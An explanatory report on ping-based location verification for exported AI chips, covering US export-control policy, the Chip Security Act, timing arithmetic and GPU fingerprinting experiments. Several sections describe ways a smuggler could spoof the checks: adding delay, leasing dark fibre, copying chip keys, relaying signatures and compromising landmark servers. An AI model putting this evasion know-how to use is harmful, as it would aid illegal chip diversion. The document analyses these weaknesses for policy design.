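# On-chip location verification for AI chips: is it feasible, and how hard is it to spoof?

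## What on-chip location verification is and why it is disputed

On-chip location verification is a proposed way to use an exported AI chip itself to help check where it is. An AI chip here is a data-center processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that companies use to train or run large AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, enforces those restrictions.

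The leading design relies on timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes, which limits how far away the chip can be. Supporters say chips already on the market could do this after a software update. In a March 2026 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body whose members include the chip designer Nvidia, called the tracking mandates in a pending US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

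### How the United States loses sight of its chips

American firms design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so US officers have few chances to stop a shipment. The designers also often sell to intermediaries, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its final user. Each sale is an opportunity for diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. This account comes from Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Tavenner. To find diversion, BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas checks on buyers. These methods catch smugglers, but they do not give it a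 continuous record of where each chip is.

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is uncertain. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, but anything above that comes from statistical models whose builders have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise gives the examples of 50% and 90% going undetected, which would make the true total two or ten times what investigators have found.

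The existence of chip smuggling is no longer in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

### One check from start to finish

Firmware is low-level software that runs on the chip and that the manufacturer can update after sale. Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and firmware, made with a secret key stored in the chip. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that advanced chips already support attestation. Much of the case for using existing hardware depends on this. A landmark server is a trusted server at a known place that sends the timed challenge.

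Ping-based location verification puts them together. (Some authors call it delay-based.) Suppose that a chip's export terms place it in a data center in Malaysia. In its simplest form, a check would run like this:

1. The data center's operator opens a network connection between the chip and a landmark server in the region.
2. The landmark server sends a challenge containing a fresh random number and starts a clock. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
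3. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number and sends the result back.
4. The landmark server stops the clock. The elapsed time is the round-trip time, usually a matter of milliseconds. The server also checks that the signature belongs to the chip in question.
5. Software converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance, using the fact that no signal travels faster than light.
6. The system compares that distance with the place on file for the chip and stores the result. It then repeats the check, with other landmark servers and on later dates.

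The output is an upper limit on the chip's distance. If the reply is quick enough, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its declared buyer, the researcher Erich Grunewald wrote in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. If there is no reply, the chip may be in a smuggler's warehouse or in a legitimate data center with no outside connection.

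Much of the system therefore sits outside the chip. It needs landmark servers, which could be rented from cloud companies, near the main export destinations and more densely along the borders of restricted countries. It also needs a chip registry that lists where each chip is supposed to be and who holds it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise's September 2026 study with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales. Otherwise that duty would pass from one reseller to the next, and the smuggling happens through resellers.

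### Other ways of locating a chip

GPS, the obvious alternative, is poorly suited to data centers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite signals often cannot get through the walls and that an attacker can transmit counterfeit ones. Authenticating the signals partly addresses counterfeiting. Europe's Galileo system, for example, adds a cryptographic signature to its navigation messages so that a receiver can detect forged ones. But the signature does not improve indoor reception, and an attacker can still record genuine signals in one place and replay them in another.

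Looking up a chip's internet address is cheaper than timing its responses, but it is weaker evidence of location. The address shows where traffic enters the public internet, so a smuggler can give a chip a Singapore address by routing its traffic through a relay there. Timing is harder to fool this way because the detour adds delay. Inventory software, which lists the hardware in a company's racks, can be precise and convenient when the company is honest, but a company under suspicion also controls the machines that produce the list.

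Inspections are another way to check a chip's location. An official can visit the data center, or the owner can mail the chip to an inspector or show the hardware over video. A visit provides the most direct evidence, but each round of visits costs about as much as the last, and the number of chips keeps growing.

CSET judged the candidate methods by whether they were verifiable (an outsider can confirm the result), accurate (the result is close enough to the truth to be useful), secure (the method holds up against tampering) and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that every other method fell short on security and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

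Even if ping-based verification meets the criteria, the same researchers are cautious about how much it would achieve. They expect it to raise smugglers' costs and give investigators leads to follow up with physical inspections. They think it is impossible to know how much smuggling it would deter, and they write that its "significant shortcomings" have had too little attention.

### Two reports from 2024

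Two reports from 2024 did much to raise policy interest in building controls into AI chips, though neither was about locating chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND examined two designs. In offline licensing, a chip stops working unless its holder keeps renewing a license. In a "fixed set", a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a preset group of other chips, so that a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into one large cluster. These designs restrict what a chip can do but do not measure its location. Both fail if the holder can alter the chip unnoticed, so they need tamper detection as much as attestation.

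*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has a wider scope. Its central proposal is a hardened security module on every high-end data-center chip. The module would block the chip from operating without current firmware and, where regulators required one, a valid operating license. The report also describes "verification", but of the work done on a chip rather than its location. The chip's user would prove, for example, how much computation a training run used or which dataset went in. To keep track of the chips themselves, the report relies on ownership records and some form of inspection.

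The CNAS report is more directly useful on tampering. Many of the necessary features already exist in chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple, but the manufacturers did not typically design them to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings and proposed hardening the chips in stages. The first chips would be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves a permanent mark, which may be enough where inspectors visit occasionally. Later generations would be fully tamper-proof, which would make visits less necessary. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security.

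*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), builds on the CNAS work and applies these ideas to location. It presents location checks explicitly as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are, not as invasive monitoring. It also raises the possibility that, once chips have stronger built-in controls, regulators could remotely lock or slow those that turn up in restricted places, which has been associated with location verification ever since.

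### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to *Chip Security Act* (The Lobby News, 2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger with no legal training, reproduces the key passages of the committee's text. Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and only to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment.

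The mechanism does not have to be technical. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations (formal declarations by a company, not cryptographic attestations) and location trackers among the possibilities. Commerce would choose the mechanism, so the act could take full effect without using landmark servers to time chips. The budget estimate is consistent with this, as it covers ten additional BIS employees and $12 million through 2031 for writing rules, handling licenses and preparing reports.

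Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand. The other complaint is that the timeline is too slow. The one-year deadline was 180 days in the 2025 version. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. On that schedule, a law enacted in December 2026 might not bring improved mechanisms until the end of 2030.

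Two less prominent provisions of the bill matter a great deal to ping-based verification. The first would have Commerce write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited places, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stopped responding would therefore give BIS a reason to investigate. The reports would also cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to spoof a mechanism by making a chip appear to be somewhere it is not. The second provision permits but does not require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Without that record, BIS would have a harder time telling which chips had stopped responding.

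The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes a clause under which the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms "that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches and geofencing. The quoted words keep the government from citing the act to demand a kill switch, but they do not forbid a company to build one, so the group overstates the clause when it calls it a prohibition. The clause does set the act apart from the operating licenses in the 2024 reports. Under the act, a chip that fails a check is reported but keeps working.

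By July 2026, senators planned to add the bill and two others on chip exports to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, but the text of the defense package had still not been released on 4 December, though it could be within days. The bill was therefore close to passage but not yet law, and its final wording could differ from the committee's version.

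### Three separate questions

Some critics object that a chip's location does not show who controls or uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Better timing would not resolve this objection, because diversion can involve the wrong user as well as the wrong place.

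The rest of the dispute is about whether the method works, and the word "feasible" often covers three questions. One is whether anyone can build the system. Existing chips would have to be able to sign a challenge after an update, and someone would have to set up the servers and maintain the registry. A working prototype is good evidence that the chips can do their part.

The system's accuracy has to be measured. The CAIS Action Fund puts its precision at about 50 miles, but that figure depends on how real networks behave and how close the nearest landmark server is. An error of that size is harmless in the middle of a large country, but near a border it could leave unclear which country the chip is in.

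It is harder to establish whether location verification withstands a determined smuggler, because tests in which the chip's holder cooperates hardly address this. A smuggler has the chip and the time, and may have the money, to open it up and look for its secret key. With that key, the smuggler could leave a different device near the landmark server to sign the challenges. The replies would arrive on time with a valid signature while the chip ran in another country.

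## What signal delay can prove about a chip's location

Turning a reply time into a maximum distance takes one short calculation, which Brass and Aarne set out in their 2024 study for IAPS, using one-way times. For a round trip it becomes:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Processing time is the part of the measured delay that the chip spends computing its reply. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the chip can be at most 100 km away over fibre for each millisecond of round-trip time. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers 300 km per millisecond, so with any technology the limit is 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time.

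Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is near Singapore, and the chip answers a Singapore landmark in 5 ms. Even if the whole 5 ms was travel time, the chip is within 500 km over fibre, or within 750 km if its owner had a link that ran at vacuum speed. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a signal would need at least 17 ms to get there and back even at vacuum speed, so the chip is not there. The reply rules out China, but the chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur or on Sumatra instead of Singapore.

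### The chip's own computing time

If the reply takes 35 ms and the manufacturer attributes 30 ms of that to processing, subtracting the 30 ms leaves 5 ms of travel and the same 750 km limit. But the subtraction is safe only if nobody can make the chip reply faster. An owner who cut the processing to 10 ms would have 25 ms left for travel, enough for a chip up to 3,750 km away at vacuum speed. A verifier who cannot establish any minimum processing time has to count all 35 ms as travel, which raises the limit to 5,250 km, or 3,500 km over fibre. Either way, Shenzhen is possible again. The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which anyone could produce the reply, which may be much less than the usual time.

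This is a serious problem for slow methods of identification. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognizing a chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Each run of the test takes about 2.9 seconds on an Nvidia H200, and Tee and Happel warn that an adversary might optimize the code or overclock the chip to finish early. A 1% speed-up would save about 29 ms, more than a signal needs to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back over fibre.

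Signing a challenge with a key should be much quicker. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, guesses that signing takes under a millisecond and suggests a way to separate that time from network delay. The landmark sends an ordinary ping to the chip's reported address, then a challenge that the chip must sign, and subtracts the ping's round-trip time from the challenge's. This largely cancels out the effect of congestion on the route. If the difference is longer than the signing time measured in a laboratory, the chip may be somewhere beyond the reported address.

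The owner controls the machine that answers the ordinary ping, and can conceal a detour by delaying only those answers, which increases the amount subtracted. The post acknowledges this weakness and proposes checking the baseline against neighboring addresses. The comparison may help explain a slow reply, but it should not replace the plain distance bound, which stays valid however the owner manipulates the delay.

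### Why a slow reply proves little

A fast reply from the right chip shows that it is close to the landmark, but a slow reply is compatible with almost any location. The owner can hold back a reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer, because the owner can't sign a fresh challenge before it arrives. Alpay and Alpay (2026) call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*.

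A chip can respond slowly even when it is in its declared location, because commercial arrangements between networks often send internet traffic far from the direct path. IAPS traced a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. It also found that the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the one from Seoul to Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul.

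IAPS's later design document, which draws on interviews with seven professors, proposes two remedies for noisy measurements. Each landmark pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest result, since congestion can only add time. Officials then compare results over hours or days and act only on a persistent pattern. These remedies work for temporary congestion, but they don't help when a data center's provider always routes traffic through another country, because even the fastest ping then includes the delay from the detour.

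Some location schemes check only whether the declared site is compatible with the measurements. This test is weak because a smuggler can pass it by slowing every reply until the possible area covers both the declared site and the real one. Even when nobody was cheating, one of the Alpay and Alpay measurements of a GPU in Sofia gave a possible area so large that it included Reykjavik.

A stricter rule is to clear a chip only when the area where it could be contains no restricted territory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach, under which regulators could assume that a chip is in a forbidden location if the measurements cannot rule that out. A smuggler would then gain nothing by slowing the chip's replies, but honest owners with poor connections would have to prove their chips' location some other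 way.

The stricter rule also protects against an owner who delays replies to some landmarks more than others to shift a chip's estimated position. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues in which such delays moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Those delays work against a method that estimates the chip's most likely position. Under the stricter rule, each reply time sets only a maximum distance, which defines a circle around the landmark. Added delay can only enlarge these circles, so the chip's true position stays inside all of them.

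### Private lines and the choice of speed limit

ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), co-written by a company that sells location technology, accepts that a smuggler can add delay but calls making a chip appear closer to a server than it is "physically impossible". That is correct if the verifier calculates with the speed of light in a vacuum, the reply comes from the right chip and the landmark reports the time accurately. Practical designs tend to drop the first condition and assume a slower signal to get smaller circles.

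The IAPS design document converts delay to distance through calibration. Landmarks at known locations ping one another, and software fits a curve relating delay to distance so that about 95% of the observations fall below it. The curve gives the greatest distance that a given delay normally represents. This limit is statistical and describes ordinary internet routes, which a smuggler need not use.

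Dark fibre is optical cable that a customer can lease and run privately, without the congestion and detours of the public internet. It can defeat a distance limit calibrated to normal internet traffic, but not one based on the speed of light in fibre, because its signals still cover at most 100 km per millisecond of round trip. Suppose that traffic around Gdansk, in Poland, normally covers only 30 km per millisecond of round trip. A chip in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km away, could answer a Gdansk landmark over a straight private line in about 1 ms, and the calibrated limit would wrongly place it within 30 km of Gdansk.

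IAPS estimated that such a line would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month and thought a covert adversary would have little trouble leasing one. IAPS was more optimistic in a later document, saying that attacks with dark fibre or satellite links need significant resources and specialized knowledge and risk being detected. The earlier judgment is more convincing for a short border crossing, because even $117,000 a month is small next to the value of a large shipment of chips. Records from internet providers may expose an unusual route, but they are supporting evidence and do not restore the physical guarantee.

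Calculating the chip's maximum distance with the speed of light in fibre prevents a leased line from making the chip seem closer than it is. Radio or laser links could in principle still beat that limit, although switching a signal between fibre and another medium adds delay. Only using the speed of light in a vacuum rules out faster links entirely, but it gives a much larger maximum distance for the same delay.

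An example in the IAPS study shows how much the result depends on the assumed signal speed. A chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka, and the average one-way time between data centers in the two cities is 4.665 ms. At fibre speed, that puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, so the study concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. If the chip were in Shanghai, the average would be 24.24 ms and the limit 4,848 km, which would not rule China out. But at vacuum speed the Tokyo chip's limit grows to 1,400 km, and Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the test can't rule China out for the honest chip either.

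After trying real ping times, IAPS expected honest chips to fail the vacuum-speed test often, perhaps more than half the time. In this example, a landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem. Where no landmark is close enough, a verifier could use the vacuum limit to clear chips and the calibrated limit to decide which of the remaining chips to investigate first.

### Copied identities

All of this assumes that the reply comes from the chip in question. Fresh challenges defeat a simple relay, in which a computer near the landmark forwards the challenge to the real chip abroad. The real chip still has to sign the reply, so the round-trip time includes the journey abroad and back.

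A copied key removes that protection, because the computer near the landmark can then sign the replies itself. A tighter limit on signal speed does not help, and a closer landmark only makes the false location look more precise. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the whole method depends on keys that the chip's owner cannot read, which is a matter of hardware security rather than timing. A physical inspection could expose the fraud by finding a different device where the registry lists an AI chip.

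Tee and Happel would avoid the stored key by giving the chip a different random seed at each check. The chip uses the seed to run a test whose result depends on its physical peculiarities. The seeds must be unpredictable and too numerous for an owner to work through in advance, or the owner could record the answers before moving the chip. Their method would also fail if someone could simulate the chip well enough to answer in time.

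The server around the chip is a less obvious weakness, because most AI chips cannot run the network protocol themselves and rely on the server's ordinary processor (CPU) to do it. The IAPS design document requires that the CPU only pass on messages the AI chip has signed and never be able to copy the chip's credentials or use them remotely. The chip must also sign during the timed interval. If it signed only once, to open the connection, and the CPU answered the timed pings afterwards, the measurement would locate the CPU. A smuggler could then leave an ordinary server in Malaysia to answer the pings and connect it to the AI chip in China only for the opening signature.

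### Compromised landmarks

An attacker who controls a landmark can make it report that a reply took 3 ms when it took 30 ms, without changing any signals. If the verifier trusts a single landmark, that false report is enough to clear a chip in the wrong country. If software combines many landmarks, the damage is smaller but still serious. IAPS cites a result by Jiang and colleagues that an attacker with a third of the landmarks could move an estimated location by about 700 km.

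The main defense is to have several independent landmarks near each site and require their measurements to agree. ASF and GeoComply add that landmarks should regularly ping one another. Since their positions are known, an impossible signal time between two of them would reveal a faulty clock or a moved server. These pings would not reveal a landmark that reports accurate times for its neighbors but false times for one customer's chips. To catch that, the verifier has to compare several landmarks' reports about the same chip.

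Such errors can occur without an attacker. When Alpay and Alpay located a GPU with 169 public measurement probes, one probe reported a time of under a millisecond, which was physically impossible because its registered location was too far away. They attributed the result to an error in the probe's registered location and discarded it because the other 168 probes agreed.

An attacker might also flood the landmarks with traffic to disable them. The IAPS document notes that most such attacks last only hours, so repeating the checks limits the harm. Physical access is a greater concern. Chinese security services could get to a landmark inside China, but an anti-smuggling system does not need one there, because it only has to show that chips are still in permitted countries. It does not have to find where in China a missing chip has gone.

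### Where landmarks have to be

A single landmark can show that a chip is outside restricted territory only if the nearest such territory is farther from the landmark than the distance bound. With several landmarks, only the area where their circles overlap has to lie outside that territory.

Calculating conservatively makes it harder to prove that a chip is inside a border. Even if the fibre connection is perfectly straight, a distance limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum is one and a half times the chip's true distance from the landmark. The border must therefore be more than one and a half times as far from the landmark as the chip is, and real routes are less direct, which increases the ratio. A landmark is most useful when it is close to the chip and on the side away from the border.

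Showing that a chip is outside restricted countries is easy in much of the world. IAPS thought that several landmark servers each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because they are far from restricted countries. East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe would need about one for each major city or subregion, bringing the total to several dozen at most. AI Frontiers gives a figure of fewer than 500 for good accuracy worldwide, but that is for estimating where a chip is, which takes more servers than showing that it is outside a few countries.

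How precisely signal delay can locate a chip depends on the servers' network connections and distance from the chip, as well as their number. The IAPS design document recommends placing servers in data centers that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers, because a cloud company's private network can add delay. Alpay and Alpay obtained a tightest circle of 79 km for one GPU in a region with many probes, and 298 km for another whose nearest reliable probe was farther away.

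A chip registry makes a given set of landmarks more effective, because smugglers could otherwise declare almost any convenient location after the fact. A chip registered for use in Canada has to keep responding as quickly as a chip there would, and a buyer in South Africa cannot fake that by manipulating delay. IAPS concluded that smugglers would need chips registered within a few hundred kilometers of where they meant to use them.

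Signal delay is still hard to use near borders. The LessWrong post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* calculates the limits for a landmark in Seoul, about 38 km from North Korea. If signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a chip would have to reply within 0.25 ms to rule out North Korea, and within 2.56 ms to rule out China, which is 385 km away at its nearest. A chip in Seoul could realistically meet the 2.56 ms limit, but 0.25 ms leaves almost no time for routing equipment, let alone for a signature. According to the post, a typical round trip between two of Microsoft's cloud regions inside South Korea takes 10 ms, which corresponds to a distance of 1,500 km at that speed. Satellite signals that resist forgery could supplement timing near borders.

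The landmark can also be placed inside the data center. Bill Foster, a physicist and member of Congress who helped introduce the Chip Security Act in the House, proposes this in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025). A trusted device on the building's internal network would challenge each GPU in turn, and a signed reply in under 10 microseconds would show that the GPU is within a mile. Foster suggests that a locked-down iPhone, which can find its own position by satellite, would be good enough.

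The arithmetic is right, but the 10 microseconds must include the time taken to sign. If signing took a full millisecond and the verifier could not safely subtract it, the limit would be about 150 km. The people being checked would also hold the trusted device, so they could try to tamper with it, or move it together with the chips while feeding it false satellite signals.

### Chips that do not answer

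The simplest way for an owner to avoid a distance measurement is to keep the chip from replying, by cutting the power, blocking the connection or refusing to run the software. Better timing can't prevent this. A missing reply is informative only if a registry shows that the chip should be answering and someone follows up. Owners also need clear instructions to let the pings through, because a normal data center firewall would block them.

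A chip may stop responding for legitimate reasons, such as hardware failure. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing center in which about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose around 450 a year to ordinary faults. A few smuggled servers could go unnoticed among these failures, but thousands of chips that stopped responding in the same month would stand out. Under the IAPS design document, owners would therefore have to report resales and retirements so that investigators can exclude those chips.

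Regular checks are most useful against smugglers who move chips after installation. Foster described a data center in Singapore that passed an inspection by Nvidia and was empty when the inspectors returned a week or two later. If those chips had been responding to a landmark every day, their responses would have stopped on the day they were removed, or resumed later with a longer delay. A sudden change in a chip's usual round-trip time is worth investigating even when the new time is still consistent with the declared site, although a new internet route can cause the same change.

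Some operators disconnect their most sensitive systems from outside networks for security, so chips in these offline data centers cannot answer an external landmark, even if the operator is honest. O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with such sites as an open research question. A device inside the building could do the timing, but someone would have to carry its signed results out or approve a restricted connection to send them. Otherwise, these sites need physical inspections.

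The method also cannot locate chips before installation, because a chip in a crate has no power or network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that timing therefore cannot detect a diversion during shipping or warehousing. This is a large gap because, according to Transformer, investigations have found that smuggling typically happens in transit along established trade routes. A registry could narrow the gap by setting a date by which each shipment's chips must first respond to a landmark. If the chips missed that date, officials would know which shipment to look for, but by then the chips might already be running in another country.

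## Tests of timing accuracy and chip identity

Much of the evidence on how well timing can verify a location comes from ordinary computers. Abdou (2015) studied the problem in *Internet Location Verification*, a doctoral thesis at Carleton University, years before the United States restricted AI chips. The work was meant for banks and video services, which need to know whether customers are where they claim to be.

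### Abdou's triangle test

In Abdou's protocol, Client Presence Verification, three trusted servers form a triangle around the claimed location. The servers and the user's computer exchange timestamped messages, which the servers use to estimate the delay between each pair of machines. Internet traffic often takes different routes in each direction, so the servers estimate the delay each way and use the shorter one, which is usually a better guide to distance.

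The protocol then treats the delays as lengths and compares areas. If a computer P is inside the triangle XYZ, lines from P to the corners divide it into three smaller triangles that exactly fill it:

area(XYP) + area(YZP) + area(ZXP) = area(XYZ)

If P is outside, the three areas add up to more than the whole. Real delays never fit this equation exactly, so the protocol allows some tolerance, repeats the measurement many times and accepts the claim if enough rounds pass.

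Abdou tested it in April 2013 on 80 computers in the United States and Canada that belonged to PlanetLab, a research network. Some of the computers formed 34 triangles with sides of roughly 260 to 1,100 km. For each triangle, each of the remaining computers reported the triangle's center as its location. The reporting computer was inside the triangle in 146 of the 2,447 experiments and outside it in the other 2,301. In half of the outside cases, it was less than 700 km from the triangle's nearest side.

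The protocol rejected 12.3% of the computers that were inside and accepted 9% of those outside. Computers near an edge caused many of these errors. When Abdou excluded honest computers whose distance from a side was less than a tenth of that side's length, false rejections fell to about 2% and false acceptances to about 1%. But this removed about two-thirds of the honest cases, leaving around 50, so the 2% represents a single computer. With the same exclusion, 100 rounds, or ten minutes of measurement, were about as accurate as the full hour.

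These rates are probably better than a live system would achieve. Abdou chose the tolerance and passing score for each triangle knowing the computers' true locations, and counted errors on the same computers. Many PlanetLab machines also used academic networks, which may behave differently from commercial ones. More importantly for smuggling, the outsiders gave false locations but did not tamper with the delays, so the false-acceptance rate covers only false claims made without tampering. For tampering, the thesis gives a geometric argument that adding delay cannot make an outsider appear to be inside the triangle.

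Three of the computers had unusually long delays that Abdou could not explain. Similar delays in an AI data center's connection would affect every chip in the building, so a few sites might produce thousands of false alarms. One inspection could clear all the alarms at a site.

### What a signature adds to a ping

Abdou also found that attackers could manipulate unauthenticated pings to make a machine seem nearer or farther away than it was. If the chip signs its replies to fresh challenges, its owner can only add delay, so the chip can't be made to seem nearer.

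The signature also fills a gap in Abdou's protocol, which does not require the user's computer to hold a secret key. The protocol can show that some machine inside the triangle is answering, but not which one, so a purpose-built relay could answer for a computer elsewhere. Abdou addressed this by making each user solve computational puzzles, which limits how many users one relay can serve. An AI chip with its own key is better for the verifier because each reply has to come from a particular registered device.

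In some designs the chip has to authenticate the servers too. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus describes a chip that works out its own location by pinging Google's servers. The owner of a private data center can set up impostor servers that answer quickly, making the chip calculate that it is near Google's servers. Landmark servers avoid this problem by timing the exchange themselves, but in the IAPS design document the chip and the landmark still authenticate each other before the timing starts.

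More recent timing systems come closer to the precision needed for export enforcement. IAPS cites a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz that was accurate to within about 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng et al., 2024) describes a working location service that located machines to within 100 km across much of the test area, and IAPS says the US test used 450 landmarks. These results make country-level checks plausible, but they come from regions with dense networks. IAPS acknowledges that accuracy in the permitted countries "requires empirical validation". The most useful place to test this would be Southeast Asia, where much of the suspected diversion takes place.

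### The H100 demonstration

At least one demonstration has used an actual AI chip, Nvidia's H100. Transformer reported in 2025 that the demonstration succeeded and that its landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a service for running software on Google's machines. The article omits who built the system, how many chips were tested, what distances were measured and whether anyone tried to fool it. No accuracy figures or attack results appear to be public.

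The demonstration is therefore modest evidence that an H100 can be used in a timed check and that the landmarks can run on rented infrastructure. It provides no error rate to compare with Abdou's.

Even a test without an attacker could usefully measure how long an H100 takes to sign a challenge, for which *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives only a guess. A published test that used chips at known distances and separated signing time from network delay would show how tight the limit could be in practice.

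### How safe the key is

The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip's protection of its key. Manufacturers can install a key before the chip enters the supply chain. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that his company does this at the factory, so customers can verify a chip's origin even without a paper trail. James Petrie, a compute-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the company's secret key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and hard to remove.

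Nvidia's attestation keys are part of its confidential computing system, which protects customers' data while the chip is processing it. Tee and Happel, citing an Nvidia white paper, say the company did not design this system to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. They warn that such attackers could potentially extract the keys. This limit may be acceptable to a cloud customer worried about a provider's software, but it matters more in export enforcement, where the suspect owns the chip and can take it to a laboratory.

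Spoofing also becomes harder as the number of chips grows. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, every chip has a unique key, so a smuggler who copied one key could disguise only one chip. Hiding 10,000 chips would take 10,000 copied keys, plus enough equipment near the declared sites to respond to location checks in the chips' place. If copying a key damaged the chip, smuggling that chip would be of little use. The cost of extracting each key is therefore as important as whether extraction is possible, but Tee and Happel do not estimate it.

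Retired chips are another possible source of keys. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who recovered the secrets from decommissioned hardware could in theory give a processor "an entirely different life". A chip registry would have to cancel a chip's identity when the owner scrapped the chip, or someone could still use the old key to impersonate it.

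### Recognizing a chip without its key

Tee and Happel's program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. This order serves as a hardware fingerprint, which would replace a stored key. Small physical differences make the order vary between GPUs. A random seed determines which thread races in each unit and how long it waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint from the same GPU.

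They rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. On each GPU, they ran the program ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the record made before sale and the other two as later checks. They then matched each check to the most similar fingerprint on record and repeated the analysis for the different ways of dividing the runs.

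A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%). In a separate test of eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints, as the method requires.

This is a good result for a first attempt, but the task was easier than real verification. Every GPU being checked was already on record, and the program only had to choose the best match among 24. It would find a best match even for an impostor, so an enforcement system would also have to decide when the best match is too poor to accept. The accuracy figures do not measure how often it would decide wrongly. Fingerprints from the same GPU were usually similar but occasionally varied a lot, so a strict cutoff would reject some genuine chips.

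Tee and Happel acknowledge that the method needs testing on many more GPUs and seeds. They have not established whether a fingerprint survives transport, a restart or a change in temperature, all of which an exported chip will experience. Because they developed the program by trial and error, without detailed knowledge of the chip's internal workings, it is hard to tell whether someone could simulate a GPU well enough to forge its answers. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who had defeated the known ones could still face a new one at the next check.

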